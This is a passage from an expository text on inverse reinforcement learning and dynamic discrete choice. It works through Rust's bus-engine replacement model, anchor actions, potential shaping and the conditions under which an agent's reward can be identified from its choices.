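In these equations, p(j) is the probability of moving up j bands and V is the soft value function. The step from U to Q works only because Rust assumes that this month's shocks carry no information about next month's shocks or mileage. Otherwise Q would depend on the shocks, and the softmax rule would not hold. If keeping and replacing led to the same future, the last terms would cancel and only immediate costs would matter, as they did for the doctor.

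### The nested fixed-point algorithm

There is no formula that turns Zurcher's choices directly into costs. Rust therefore searched for the costs that made the recorded choices most probable:

1. Count how often buses move up by zero, one or two bands. This gives the transition model without any assumption about Zurcher's costs.
2. Guess RC and the rate at which c(x) rises.
3. Solve the soft Bellman equation for this guess, which gives Q for both actions in all 90 bands.
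4. Compute the probability of each recorded decision from the softmax rule and multiply them all together. The product is the likelihood of the guess.
5. Adjust the guess to raise the likelihood and return to step 3, until no adjustment helps.

The solution in step 3 is a *fixed point*, meaning that putting the right V into the equation gives back the same V. The search for it is nested inside the search for the costs. One can find V by starting anywhere and applying the equation repeatedly, but each round only multiplies the error by γ. With a monthly γ of 0.9999, it takes about 23,000 rounds to gain one decimal place. Rust used a version of Newton's method, which typically needed two rounds and about a minute on an IBM PC.

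Costs can be inferred from choices only relative to the noise level λ, so Rust used the garage's prices to convert his estimates into dollars. For the 1975 buses, he estimated that a replacement cost 10.1 times λ. The actual price was $7,513, so λ must be about $746. The table gives his results for a running cost that rises linearly. The last row gives the estimates he obtained by assuming that Zurcher ignored the future, converted into dollars in the same way.

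| | Newer buses | 1975 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a replacement | $9,499 | $7,513 |
| Rise in monthly running cost per 5,000 miles | $3.75 | $1.70 |
| Extra monthly cost at 300,000 miles | $225 | $102 |
| Rise per 5,000 miles if Zurcher ignored the future | about $126 | about $70 |

Zurcher's belief that running costs rose more than twice as fast on the newer buses would explain why he replaced their engines sooner.

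### Did Zurcher look ahead?

Rust fitted the model with γ = 0.9999 and again with γ = 0. A manager with γ = 0 replaces an engine only when this month's running cost, shocks included, exceeds the price of a new one. The model with γ = 0.9999 fits better. If Zurcher had been short-sighted, a gap in fit at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time for the newer buses and 5% for the 1975 buses. Rust concluded that Zurcher clearly wasn't short-sighted.

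*Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (Ferrall, 2021) rebuilt the analysis with new code and found that ten of the monthly mileage changes for the 1975 buses belonged in a different category. Correcting them changed the 5% to 8%. The data archive for a later version of the paper gives essentially the same probabilities as Rust did for all six of his main tests, so data processing probably isn't the main weakness.

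The shape of the cost curve matters more. For the 1975 buses, adding foresight to the model raises the log-likelihood by 1.87 if running costs are linear in mileage, but by only 0.10 if they are cubic. If the cost can take any value in each mileage band, foresight does not improve the fit. Rust acknowledged this in a footnote. Unless the observer knows something about the shape of the reward function, any discount factor can fit the choices.

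Rust replied that we do know something about running costs. Under the short-sighted model (γ = 0), a 1975 bus with 300,000 miles would have to cost about $4,200 a month more to run than one with a new engine, which is over half the price of a replacement. Rust also showed Zurcher several curves for the monthly probability of replacement and asked which described him best. Zurcher chose the curves from the forward-looking model, in which the probability levels off at 7 or 8% after 350,000 miles. In the short-sighted model, it rises above 20% by 450,000 miles.

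The two models also predict different responses to a change in the price of engine parts. They agree at the actual price, $4,343, because Rust fitted both to choices made at that price. The short-sighted model predicts more replacements than the forward-looking one at lower prices and fewer at higher prices. Prices hardly changed during the ten years, so the records cannot be used to test these predictions directly.

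Rust could not estimate γ precisely. Values of 0.98 and 0.999999 fitted about equally well, since a lower discount factor postpones replacement much as a higher replacement cost does. Rawat and Rust report that Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 how certain restrictions on rewards can identify the discount factor if the agent has rational expectations. Suppose two bus routes have the same running costs at every mileage, but buses on one cover twice the distance each month. A manager who ignored future costs would replace engines at the same mileage on both routes. If the replacement rates at a given mileage differ, the manager must be taking future costs into account, and the size of the difference is evidence about γ.

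### What else the model assumes

Besides a known discount factor, the move to choices over time needs several assumptions that the doctor's case did not.

Rewards must add up over time. Suppose Zurcher worried about an unusually expensive year. How much a November repair bill mattered to him would then depend on what he had spent since January, and a reward that depended only on current mileage and action could not represent this. An observer who assumed that rewards add up might mistake his worry for a higher running cost. *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?* (2024) drops this assumption, and also allows the manager to dislike risk and to earn revenue from the miles a bus covers.

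The observer must also know the state on which the agent acts. *Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) refits the model to the 1975 buses, adding a hidden engine condition that is either good or bad. At 300,000 miles, the estimated maintenance cost is $27.60 a month for an engine in good condition and $120 for one in bad condition. Rust's figure of $102 lies between the two. An observer who used it for both conditions would misjudge the benefit of anything that kept engines in good condition for longer.

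Rust assumed rational expectations, so he took Zurcher's beliefs about mileage from the odometer readings. If those beliefs were wrong, Rust would have misread Zurcher's costs, much as an observer would misread Clara. Even an experienced manager had little data at high mileages. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) counts more than 1,150 monthly observations of buses below 50,000 miles but only about 220 above 300,000, so it considers a manager who plans for the worst mileage probabilities consistent with this limited data. This caution makes little difference at Rust's estimated costs, where the shocks drive most decisions. The study had to raise both maintenance and replacement costs before the caution mattered.

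Finally, the shocks must be independent from month to month. Suppose some buses always cost more to run. Zurcher will replace their engines early, so most engines that reach 300,000 miles will belong to buses that cost less to run. An observer who ignores this will underestimate how fast costs rise on an ordinary bus. Rust tested for such differences by checking whether last month's decision helped predict this month's, given the mileage. He found no strong evidence of a problem among the 1975 buses, but clear evidence among the newer ones. *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (2018) relaxes the assumption by allowing each bus its own replacement cost and basic maintenance cost.

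### Working backwards from choice probabilities

Rust's algorithm solves Zurcher's whole planning problem again for every guess about costs. In 1993 Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid this, which also makes clear what choices reveal. Under the softmax rule,

λ log[π(a|s)/π(b|s)] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).

The observer can therefore compute differences in Q directly from how often the agent takes each action. This is the *Hotz–Miller inversion*. It does not determine the level of Q in any state, and the observer needs those levels to separate immediate rewards from future ones.

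An *anchor action* supplies the missing information. This is an action a* in each state whose reward the observer already knows. Since V(s) = Q(s,a) − λ log π(a|s) for every action, the Bellman equation for the anchor becomes

V(s) = r(s,a*) − λ log π(a*|s) + γ Σ p(s'|s,a*) V(s').

There is one such equation for each state, and only V is unknown. Kang proves that these equations have exactly one solution. After solving for V, the observer can compute Q(s,a) = V(s) + λ log π(a|s) and subtract the discounted future value to get r(s,a).

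In a simplified example, each engine in a garage is either fresh or worn, and each step is a year. A fresh engine has no extra running cost and a 50% chance of being worn by the next year. The manager never replaces a fresh engine, but he replaces 20% of the worn ones each year. Each replacement gives him a fresh engine the following year. The discount factor is 0.9 and λ is $2,000. The observer takes the replacement cost to be $8,000, based on the garage's invoices.

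The inversion gives 2,000 × log(0.2/0.8) = −2,773, so replacing a worn engine has a long-run value $2,773 lower than keeping it. The anchor equations are

V(worn) = −8,000 − 2,000 log 0.2 + 0.9 V(fresh)

V(fresh) = 0.9 × [0.5 V(fresh) + 0.5 V(worn)],

and their solution is V(worn) = −18,135 and V(fresh) = −14,838. Keeping a worn engine therefore has a Q of −18,135 + 2,000 log 0.8 = −18,582. Of this, 0.9 × (−18,135) = −16,322 lies in the future. The remaining −2,260 is the immediate reward, so the observer concludes that a worn engine costs $2,260 a year to keep.

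The inversion saves much computation, but it needs good estimates of the choice probabilities. In Rust's records, so few buses went beyond 300,000 miles that a single replacement could change the observed frequency in a mileage band from 0 to 1, and the formula gives no finite value for either.

Kang describes replacement as the anchor in Rust's model and says its cost is given in advance, but Rust estimated that cost. He could do so because he assumed it was the same at every mileage. With a brand-new engine, keeping and replacing lead to the same future, so the log-odds of keeping it over replacing it equal RC/λ. His estimate implies that Zurcher would replace a brand-new engine in about one month out of 24,000. The records for the 1975 buses cover only 4,292 bus-months, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the cost curve.

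### When the anchor is wrong

Suppose the invoices in the simplified garage omit the disruption of taking a bus off the road, which the manager counts as a further $4,000 per replacement. His true replacement cost is then $12,000, and the same calculation gives a yearly cost of $3,777 for a worn engine. The two sets of costs predict exactly the same behaviour today, so more years of records would not reveal the mistake. The table compares their predictions for the share of worn engines he replaces each year.

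| | Wrong anchor ($8,000 and $2,260) | True costs ($12,000 and $3,777) |
|---|---|---|
| Present conditions | 20% | 20% |
| The city pays $2,000 towards each replacement | 33% | 33% |
| A fresh engine has a 10% yearly chance of becoming worn | 44% | 61% |

The mistake does not affect the prediction about the subsidy. The wrong costs differ from the true ones by potential shaping, and adding the same $2,000 to both does not change that difference. The mistake does affect the prediction about more durable engines, because they change the transition model. A replacement now brings an average of ten years of low running costs instead of two, and the observer underestimates how much this is worth to the manager.

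Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) studied in general which predictions remain correct when the normalisation is wrong. Rawat and Rust quote them as saying that their results "call for caution while leaving room for optimism", because predictions about behaviour and welfare can depend on the anchor, but important classes of predictions do not. An observer can therefore check whether a particular prediction depends on the anchor before arguing about which anchor is right.

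### Doing without an anchor

Some questions can be answered without an anchor. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses the logarithm of the choice probabilities as a stand-in for the reward. In the garage, multiplying these logarithms by λ gives −$3,219 for replacing a worn engine, −$446 for keeping it and zero for a fresh engine. These rewards explain the manager's choices perfectly, even though they are not his actual costs. They make V zero in both states, so the immediate rewards alone produce the right log-odds.

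The stand-in also gives the correct difference in return between any two policies under the current transition model. Suppose the manager starts with a fresh engine and either replaces every worn engine at once or never replaces any. Leaving the shocks aside, never replacing is better by $6,338. The true costs, the wrong anchor and the stand-in reward all give this figure. The shaping terms that separate the three rewards add up, over a whole run, to an amount that depends only on the starting state, so they cancel when the manager compares two policies.

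To recover a unique reward, an observer still needs some information beyond the choices. Van der Laan and colleagues show that it is enough to know the average reward in each state under some *reference policy*. For example, if the garage ran a trial in which it replaced one worn engine in ten at random, the average cost per worn engine would be enough, even if the accounts did not separate repairs from replacements. An anchor action is the special case of a reference policy that always takes the same action. A wrong average can mislead the observer just as a wrong anchor can. The method also provides confidence intervals without assuming a particular formula for the reward, such as Rust's straight line, but it takes the discount factor as known.

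### From 90 mileage bands to a road network

Rust's problem was small enough to solve exactly. Describing each bus by four variables with 90 values each would have produced about 66 million states, and the work in each round of Newton's method grows roughly with the cube of the number of states. Later methods avoid the full calculation by approximating the value function, often with neural networks, or by learning from recorded transitions without estimating the transition model separately.

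Rust estimated two cost parameters, while the Google Maps route model by Barnes and colleagues (2024) has 360 million parameters. According to Rawat and Rust, the inferred reward captures how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and using it improved the quality of recommended routes worldwide by 16 to 24%. Recommending a route does not change where each road leads, so this use of the reward avoids the kind of change that made the prediction about durable engines wrong.

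## All the rewards that fit one pattern of behaviour: a two-state example

In the simplified garage, two sets of costs explained the manager's choices equally well. Infinitely many others would too, and for a soft-optimal agent one short formula generates them all. Computer scientists first studied agents that always choose perfectly, for which the problem is worse.

### When the agent never errs

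Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the general problem of inferring a reward from behaviour. Rudolf Kalman had posed a special case in 1964, for control systems with quadratic costs. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with noticing that the answer is not unique. A constant reward fits anything a perfect agent does, as Amin and Singh also pointed out. Another reward that always fits gives one unit for the action the observer saw in each state and nothing for any other action.

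*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) worked out the full set of rewards that fit a given optimal policy. In a small example, a passenger is either in town (state A) or at the beach (state B) and takes one of two buses each day. From either state, bus a goes to the beach with probability 0.9 and bus b goes there with probability 0.1; otherwise, the bus goes to town. The discount factor is 0.9.

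Suppose for now that the reward depends only on the state, as Ng and Russell did. The buses then differ only in where they lead. If a passenger who chooses perfectly always takes bus a, it must be true in both states that

Σ [p(s'|s,a) − p(s'|s,b)] V(s') ≥ 0.

Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this condition from the Bellman equation. In this example, the condition is 0.8 × (V(B) − V(A)) ≥ 0. Because the buses run the same way from both places, V(B) − V(A) equals r(B) − r(A). The observer therefore learns only that the passenger likes the beach at least as much as the town, and the passenger may be indifferent between them.

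Ng and Russell addressed this by picking the reward that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by the largest margin, which can be found efficiently by linear programming. The rewards need a size limit, since doubling them all doubles the margin. If the limits are −1 and 1, the method gives the town −1 and the beach 1. Those numbers come from the limits, so a passenger with only a mild preference for the beach would get the same ones.

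A soft-optimal passenger reveals more, because the frequency of her choices gives an equation for the rewards rather than an inequality. If she takes bus a on 90% of days and λ is 1, her log-odds of taking it are log 9 = 2.2. They must equal 0.9 × 0.8 × (r(B) − r(A)), so the beach is worth 3.05 units more to her than the town. This calculation assumes that her reward doesn't depend on which bus she takes. If it can, many rewards fit her choices again.

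### One reward for every value function

Fix the environment, the noise level and a policy π that gives every action some positive probability in every state. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v of the state, there is exactly one reward that makes π the soft-optimal policy and v its value function:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s'|s,a) v(s').

At most one reward function r fits a given policy π and value function v. A soft-optimal agent has λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − v(s), where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s'|s,a) v(s'). Substituting for Q and solving for r gives r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s'|s,a) v(s').

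It remains to show that the formula always works, whatever v is. Take the reward it gives and try v as the solution of the soft Bellman equation. Then Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s), and the smooth maximum over actions is

λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s) = v(s),

because the probabilities sum to one. So v solves the equation, and the softmax rule returns π.

To complete the proof, we show that v is the equation's only solution and therefore the agent's true value function. Let V be any solution, and let D be the largest amount by which V exceeds v in any state. If the values of all next states rise by at most D, every Q rises by at most γD, and so does the smooth maximum. Hence D ≤ γD, and since γ is less than 1, D cannot be positive. The same argument with V and v swapped shows that V never falls below v, so the two are equal.

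The observer can choose v freely, so there is one free number for each state. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state sum to one, which again leaves n free. One of these is harmless, since adding the same amount to v in every state only adds a constant to the reward, but the other n − 1 can matter.

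Rust's model of the bus garage has 90 mileage bands and two actions, so it has 180 rewards. Perfect records would give 90 replacement probabilities, which would leave 90 degrees of freedom in the rewards. Rust's assumption that replacement costs the same at every mileage removes 89 of them, and setting the extra running cost of a new engine to zero removes the last. An anchor action also removes all 90, by fixing one reward in each state.

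Economists had this result earlier. As Kang recounts, Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that two rewards produce the same choice probabilities in a given environment exactly when their difference has the form

r₁(s,a) − r₂(s,a) = Φ(s) − γ Σ p(s'|s,a) Φ(s')

for some function Φ of the state. This follows from the formula of Cao and colleagues in one step. Write it down for r₁ and for r₂ and subtract. The policy is the same, so the logarithms cancel, and Φ is the difference between the two value functions.

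### Two passengers with the same habits

Dora and Emil both take each bus half the time in either state, with a noise level of 1. Dora's value function is zero in both states, and Emil's is 0 in town and 1 at the beach. Since log 0.5 = −0.693, the formula gives Emil a reward of −0.693 + 0 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = −1.503 for taking bus a from town. The other rewards follow in the same way.

| | Dora | Emil |
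|---|---|---|
| Bus a from town | −0.693 | −1.503 |
| Bus b from town | −0.693 | −0.783 |
| Bus a from the beach | −0.693 | −0.503 |
| Bus b from the beach | −0.693 | 0.217 |

We can check Emil's column by adding the discounted future value to each reward. From town, bus a has a Q of −1.503 + 0.81 = −0.693 and bus b has a Q of −0.783 + 0.09 = −0.693. From the beach, both buses have a Q of 0.307. The two buses are equally good in each place, so he takes each one half the time. Because he has two equally good options, his soft values are 0.693 higher than these Q-values, which gives the required values of 0 in town and 1 at the beach.

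Dora doesn't care where she is or which bus she takes. Emil gets one more unit of reward for each day he starts at the beach, but he gets 0.72 less for taking bus a than bus b, perhaps because bus a is crowded. Taking bus a raises his chance of being at the beach tomorrow by 0.8, which is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72 to him today and exactly cancels his dislike of the bus.

Now the bus company swaps the two routes, so that bus a leads to the beach with probability 0.1 and bus b with probability 0.9. Dora still takes bus a on 50% of days. For Emil, bus b is now both the more pleasant ride and the better way to the beach. Its advantage is 0.72 + 0.72 = 1.44, so he takes bus a on 1/(1 + e^1.44) = 19% of days.

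Rewards that fit today's choices perfectly can give any forecast strictly between 0 and 100%. If the beach is worth k units more than the town in the value function, where k can be any real number, the forecast share of days on bus a after the swap is 1/(1 + e^(1.44k)). This is 5% for k = 2 and 81% for k = −1.

Changing the discount factor would also make the two passengers behave differently. If γ fell to 0.5 under the old routes, the beach tomorrow would no longer make up for the crowded bus, and Emil would take bus a on 42% of days. A cheaper fare on one bus would not make them behave differently, for the same reason that the city's subsidy for new engines did not separate the two sets of garage costs.

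Cao and colleagues connect this to a criticism made by the economist Robert Lucas in 1976. People's decision rules depend on their circumstances, so a government that changes those circumstances cannot rely on patterns in past behaviour to forecast the effect. For such forecasts, the observer needs the agent's actual reward, not just one that fits its past behaviour.

They also demonstrate the problem in a larger example with ten states, five actions, and randomly generated rewards and transitions. They gave a program the exact policy and transition model, and it searched for rewards from six random starting points. The rewards it found reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true ones, because the policy contains only 40 independent numbers, too few to determine 50 rewards.

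### Potential shaping

The difference between Emil's reward and Dora's is a case of potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell described this kind of change in 1999, but they attached it to whole transitions. To the reward for going from s to s' they added

F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where Φ, the potential, can be any function of the state. Over a run that starts in s₀, the discounted additions are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each new term cancels part of the one before, and the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot change where it started, so the additions don't affect which actions are best. This reasoning doesn't involve the transition model at all, and it therefore holds in every environment with the same discount factor.

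Yet Emil changed his behaviour when the routes changed, because the rewards in his column are averages over the old routes. A third passenger, Felix, has a reward that does attach to transitions. He gets one unit more on days when he starts at the beach, and he doesn't mind crowds, but he pays an entrance fee of 0.9 whenever a trip ends at the beach, whichever bus he took. Averaged over the old routes, his rewards are the same as Emil's in all four rows. After the swap, bus b is the one that usually leads to the fee. But being at the beach tomorrow is still worth exactly 0.9 to him today, which cancels the fee, so he remains indifferent and takes each bus half the time.

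Skalse and Abate warned of this danger, which also arose when the trains began to wait and Ana and Bea stopped behaving alike. Emil and Felix behave alike under the old routes but differently under the new ones. Dora and Felix behave alike under any routes, and only a change in the discount factor would make their behaviour differ. Defining every reward on transitions would not resolve the ambiguity, because the observer would have to find eight rewards instead of four from the same two observed probabilities.

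Cao and colleagues point out that shaping does not account for all the ambiguity when the agent is perfectly optimal. Two perfectly optimal passengers could both take bus a every day although one likes the beach far more than the other, and no potential turns one passenger's reward into the other's. Shaping does account for all the ambiguity when the agent is soft-optimal and the environment is fixed.

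### Why log π describes a short-sighted agent

Dora's reward, with v zero everywhere, is just λ log π(a|s), the stand-in that van der Laan and colleagues used. Cao and colleagues argue that many methods adopt something like it without saying so. These methods assume that the probability of a whole course of events is proportional to the probabilities of its transitions times the exponential of its total reward. A soft-optimal agent's behaviour has that form, step by step, if π(a|s) is proportional to exp(r(s,a)/λ), which means that every state has the same value. Such an agent has no reason to consider where its actions lead. (If every action has a certain outcome, the methods' assumption is also consistent with a soft-optimal agent that looks ahead.)

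An observer who takes λ log π as the reward will predict that behaviour stays the same however the transition model changes. With this reward, v = 0 solves the soft Bellman equation for any transition probabilities, so the agent always follows π. In the garage example, the observer would still predict 20% if engines became more durable, but the correct figure is 61%.

Since λ log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s), it measures the action's *advantage*, which is how good the action is compared with the value of the state, counting future rewards. Kang shows that a popular method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, may recover only the advantage. The method trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from those of an imitating program, and trains the program to fool the classifier. If training fully succeeds, the classifier's score for a step is the logarithm of the expert's choice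 probability. The Hotz–Miller inversion gets the same quantity directly from the choice frequencies. Separating the immediate reward from this score requires further assumptions, including some about the transitions.

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning that looks for a reward that makes the expert's behaviour as close to optimal as possible. They show that when every candidate reward has the form λ log π, this method is equivalent to *behavioural cloning*, which imitates the expert by fitting a policy directly to the recorded choices, without inferring a reward.

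### Infinitely many states and actions never taken

Cao and colleagues prove their theorem for a finite number of states and actions, so it does not cover continuous actions such as turning a steering wheel to any angle. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, for problems with a fixed number of steps. They show that a change of reward leaves the probability distribution over runs the same exactly when the change consists of potential shaping plus changes at states and actions that the agent encounters with probability zero.

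The extra freedom is in the rewards for actions the agent never takes. Dora and Emil use both buses, so there is none in their case. But a driver who picks an angle from a continuous range has zero probability of picking exactly 12 degrees, so the reward for that angle could be a million without affecting her driving. The same is true of rewards in places she can't reach from where she starts.

Observers often describe a reward as a weighted sum of features, such as travel time and comfort. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the combinations of weights that can't be identified don't depend on the agent's true weights, so an observer who knows the environment can work them out in advance. Suppose a bus passenger has one weight for being at the beach and another for taking bus a. Under the old routes, an observer can learn only the second weight plus 0.72 times the first from the log-odds.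 This sum is 0 for both Dora (0 + 0.72 × 0) and Emil (−0.72 + 0.72 × 1). With n recorded runs, the squared error in the combinations that can be identified from choices shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, but the error in the others need not shrink.

### Choosing the simplest reward

An observer who needs a single reward can pick the simplest one that fits. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, do this for rewards that may change over time. These rewards are more ambiguous because each state has a free number at each time step. In their test problem, an agent moves for 50 steps on a grid of 25 squares, which gives 1,250 free numbers.

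One of their criteria is *sparsity*, here meaning that the reward should change as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each period for as long as one fixed reward can explain the choices in it, then starting a new one. They prove that this always minimises the number of changes.

The other criterion is that the reward should need as few features as possible. If the rewards at each time step form the columns of a matrix, the number of features needed is the matrix's *rank*. Minimising the rank is computationally hard, so the method minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard substitute that is easier to minimise.

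Both criteria worked in simulations, although the first needed a lot of data. The algorithm found all five changes in a randomly generated reward when given either the exact policy or eight million recorded runs. It found an average of only 3.5 with one million runs and about one with 200,000. Less data leaves more uncertainty about the policy, so a reward with fewer changes fits within that uncertainty.

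For the second criterion, the true reward had two features, being at home and being at water, whose weights drifted over time. Shehab and colleagues inferred the reward on an open grid and used it to predict behaviour on two altered grids, one with barriers and one with sticky squares that the agent often failed to leave. They compared their method with one by Ashwood and colleagues that also lets weights drift and an older one by Ziebart and colleagues that assumes a constant reward. The scores below are average log-likelihoods, so values closer to zero are better.

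| Basis of the prediction | Barriers | Sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Reward with few features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Method of Ashwood and colleagues | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Method of Ziebart and colleagues | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Behaviour on the open grid, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |

Taking log π as the reward also gives the prediction in the last row. On the grid with barriers, both older methods did worse than that prediction, so their inferred rewards were less useful than assuming that the agent would keep behaving as before.

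The reward with few features did well partly because the researchers had built the true reward from two features. A real agent's reward may be more complex, and its choices alone would not show that the simple reward was wrong, since the simple reward fits them too. Neither criterion would distinguish Dora's reward from Emil's, because both rewards stay the same over time and each can be described with a single feature.

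## How the transition model decides what can be recovered: one agent in several environments

Emil takes the same buses as Dora because his dislike of bus a cancels his wish to be at the beach. Nothing can cancel in this way if a passenger cares only about places, so that her reward is r(s) and she finds both buses equally comfortable. She then gets r(s) today whichever bus she takes, so today's reward drops out of the comparison and only the future remains:

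λ log[π(a|s)/π(b|s)] = γ Σ [p(s'|s,a) − p(s'|s,b)] V(s').

Her only reason to prefer one bus to another is where it leads. So what an observer can learn about r(s) depends on whether the next state depends on her action, her current state, or both.

### The next state depends on the action alone

Ng and Russell's two buses ran the same way from town as from the beach. In such a problem the right side of the equation doesn't contain s, so the log-odds are the same in every state. The value function also becomes very simple:

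V(s) = r(s) + λ log Σ exp(γ Σ p(s'|a) V(s') / λ),

where the outer sum runs over actions. The second term is the same number in every state, so V equals r plus a constant. Constants cancel in the log-odds, which leaves

λ log[π(a|s)/π(b|s)] = γ Σ [p(s'|a) − p(s'|b)] r(s').

This is the softmax rule for a one-off choice between two lotteries, in which the utility of ending up in s' is γr(s'). Watching the passenger in many places gives no more information about r, because she faces the same choice in all of them.

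The observer gets k − 1 independent log-odds from k actions and needs n − 1 differences in reward for n states. Full recovery therefore requires at least as many actions as states. It also requires n linearly independent lotteries, meaning that none of these is a weighted sum of the others.

Two buses were enough when the only places were the town and the beach, but they are not enough once we add the hills. A new passenger, Greta, can take bus a, which goes to the beach with probability 0.7 and the hills with probability 0.1, or bus b, which has those two probabilities swapped. Both buses go to the town with probability 0.2. Greta's choices therefore show how much she prefers the beach to the hills, but the town could be her favourite place or her least favourite. If a third bus went to the town more often, we could also learn from her choices how much she likes the town compared with the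 other two places.

### The next state depends on the present state alone

If every bus from a given place leads to the same lottery, the log-odds are zero and the passenger takes each bus equally often, so any r(s) fits. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which every state is equally likely to come next, whatever the agent does. One state is worth 10 units more than the others, but the agent can't make reaching it more likely, so it chooses at random, exactly as it would if all states were worth the same.

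The paper uses the example to argue against the formula that relates a run's probability to the exponential of its total reward. The formula implies that runs through the good state should be much more common than the others, but no policy could make them so.

### The next state depends on both

Suppose instead that each place has its own routes. Each bus reaches its usual destination nine times out of ten and otherwise goes where the other bus usually goes. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, an observer records the shares in the last column.

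| Greta is in | Bus a usually goes to | Bus b usually goes to | Days on bus a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | Beach | Hills | 67% |
| Beach | Town | Hills | 33% |
| Hills | Town | Beach | 19% |

Her log-odds of taking bus a are 0.72 in town, −0.72 at the beach and −1.44 in the hills. In each place, these log-odds equal the difference in value between the two destinations multiplied by 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). The beach is therefore worth 1 more than the hills, and the hills are worth 1 more than the town. If we set V to 0 in town, it is 1 in the hills and 2 at the beach.

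The Bellman equation turns these values into rewards. From town, the discounted value of tomorrow is 0.9 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.71 with bus a and 0.99 with bus b, and the smooth maximum of the two is 2.11. Since V(town) is 0, r(town) must be −2.11. The same calculation gives 0.79 for the beach and −0.83 for the hills. The reward for a day at the beach is therefore 2.90 higher than for a day in town, and the reward for a day in the hills is 1.27 higher.

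The gap in reward between beach and town (2.90) is larger than the gap in value (2), because Greta will leave the beach the next day, whereas from town she can still go to the beach later. An observer who mistook the values for rewards would underestimate how much more she likes the beach than the town.

Two buses were enough to recover the differences in value between three places because each place offered a different pair of lotteries. With n states and two actions, there are n log-odds and only n − 1 unknown differences in value. The extra equation lets us test the assumption that Greta cares only about places. Her log-odds in the hills must equal her log-odds at the beach minus her log-odds in town, and they do, since −0.72 − 0.72 = −1.44. If she had taken bus a from the hills on 40% of days, no state-only reward could have explained her choices. Cao and colleagues prove in general that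 a state-only reward fits a policy exactly when all these equations have a common solution.

### The rank condition

The log-odds cannot detect a change in V if the change has the same expected value tomorrow whichever action the agent takes. Adding the same constant everywhere is always such a change, and it only adds a constant to the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward is identified up to a constant exactly when there are no others: *only constant functions may have an expected next value that no action affects, in any state.*

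To check this, pick one action, subtract its transition matrix from that of every other action, and stack the results. The rank of the stacked matrix must be n − 1. With Greta's latest routes the rows, in the order town, beach, hills, are 0.8 times

- (0, 1, −1) from the town,
- (1, 0, −1) from the beach,
- (1, −1, 0) from the hills.

The top row is the middle row minus the bottom row, so the rank is 2, as required. When the buses ran the same way from everywhere, all three rows were equal and the rank was 1. When the buses made no difference, the rank was 0.

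Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine had stated a related condition in 2018, when they introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. They made the reward depend only on the state so that it would carry over to new environments. Their condition requires that chains of links connect all the states, where two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. The condition fails for someone who goes from home to either the office or the park every morning and returns home every evening, because the office and the park are linked to each other but not to home. Adding 1 to the reward of being at home and subtracting 1/γ from the rewards of the office and the park does not change her behavior.

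Cao and colleagues found that Fu, Luo and Levine did not state precisely what the actions must be able to do, and that on some readings their result is false. If the agent has only one action, for example, random transitions may link every state, but there are no choices to observe. The result holds if every action has a deterministic outcome, or if each state offers as many actions with linearly independent outcome distributions as there are possible next states. Kang adds that the adversarial method separates the reward from the value function only if training reaches its exact optimum.

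### Rewards for the weather

Suppose Greta's state includes the weather, which is sunny or rainy and doesn't depend on which bus she catches. If every sunny day gives her 5 extra units wherever she is, the return of every plan she could make rises by the same amount, so she takes the same buses. In terms of the rank condition, a function that is 1 on sunny days and 0 on rainy ones isn't constant, but her choice of bus doesn't affect its expected value tomorrow.

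She might also like sunshine more at the beach than in the hills. This can affect her choices if today's weather helps to predict tomorrow's. She will then head for the beach more often on sunny days, and the observer can compare the three places separately for sun and for rain. But if tomorrow's weather is independent of today's, she can't time her beach visits for sunny days, so her choices depend only on each place's average value over sun and rain.

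Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the agent does, the reward is not identifiable from any number of agents in any number of environments, even if the weather behaves differently in each. They note that such variables are common in practice, for example customer demand in stock control or price movements in finance. The ambiguity is harmless as long as nobody can influence the weather. It would matter if Greta had to decide whether to move to a sunnier region, because we can't tell from her bus journeys what she would give up to live there.

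### Why varied routes don't help when actions have rewards

Hugo takes the same buses as Greta, but all three places have the same value to him. In town he likes bus a more than bus b by 0.72 units. He likes bus a less than bus b by 0.72 at the beach and by 1.44 in the hills. His preference may vary because each route has a different driver. We can't tell him apart from Greta using the table of shares.

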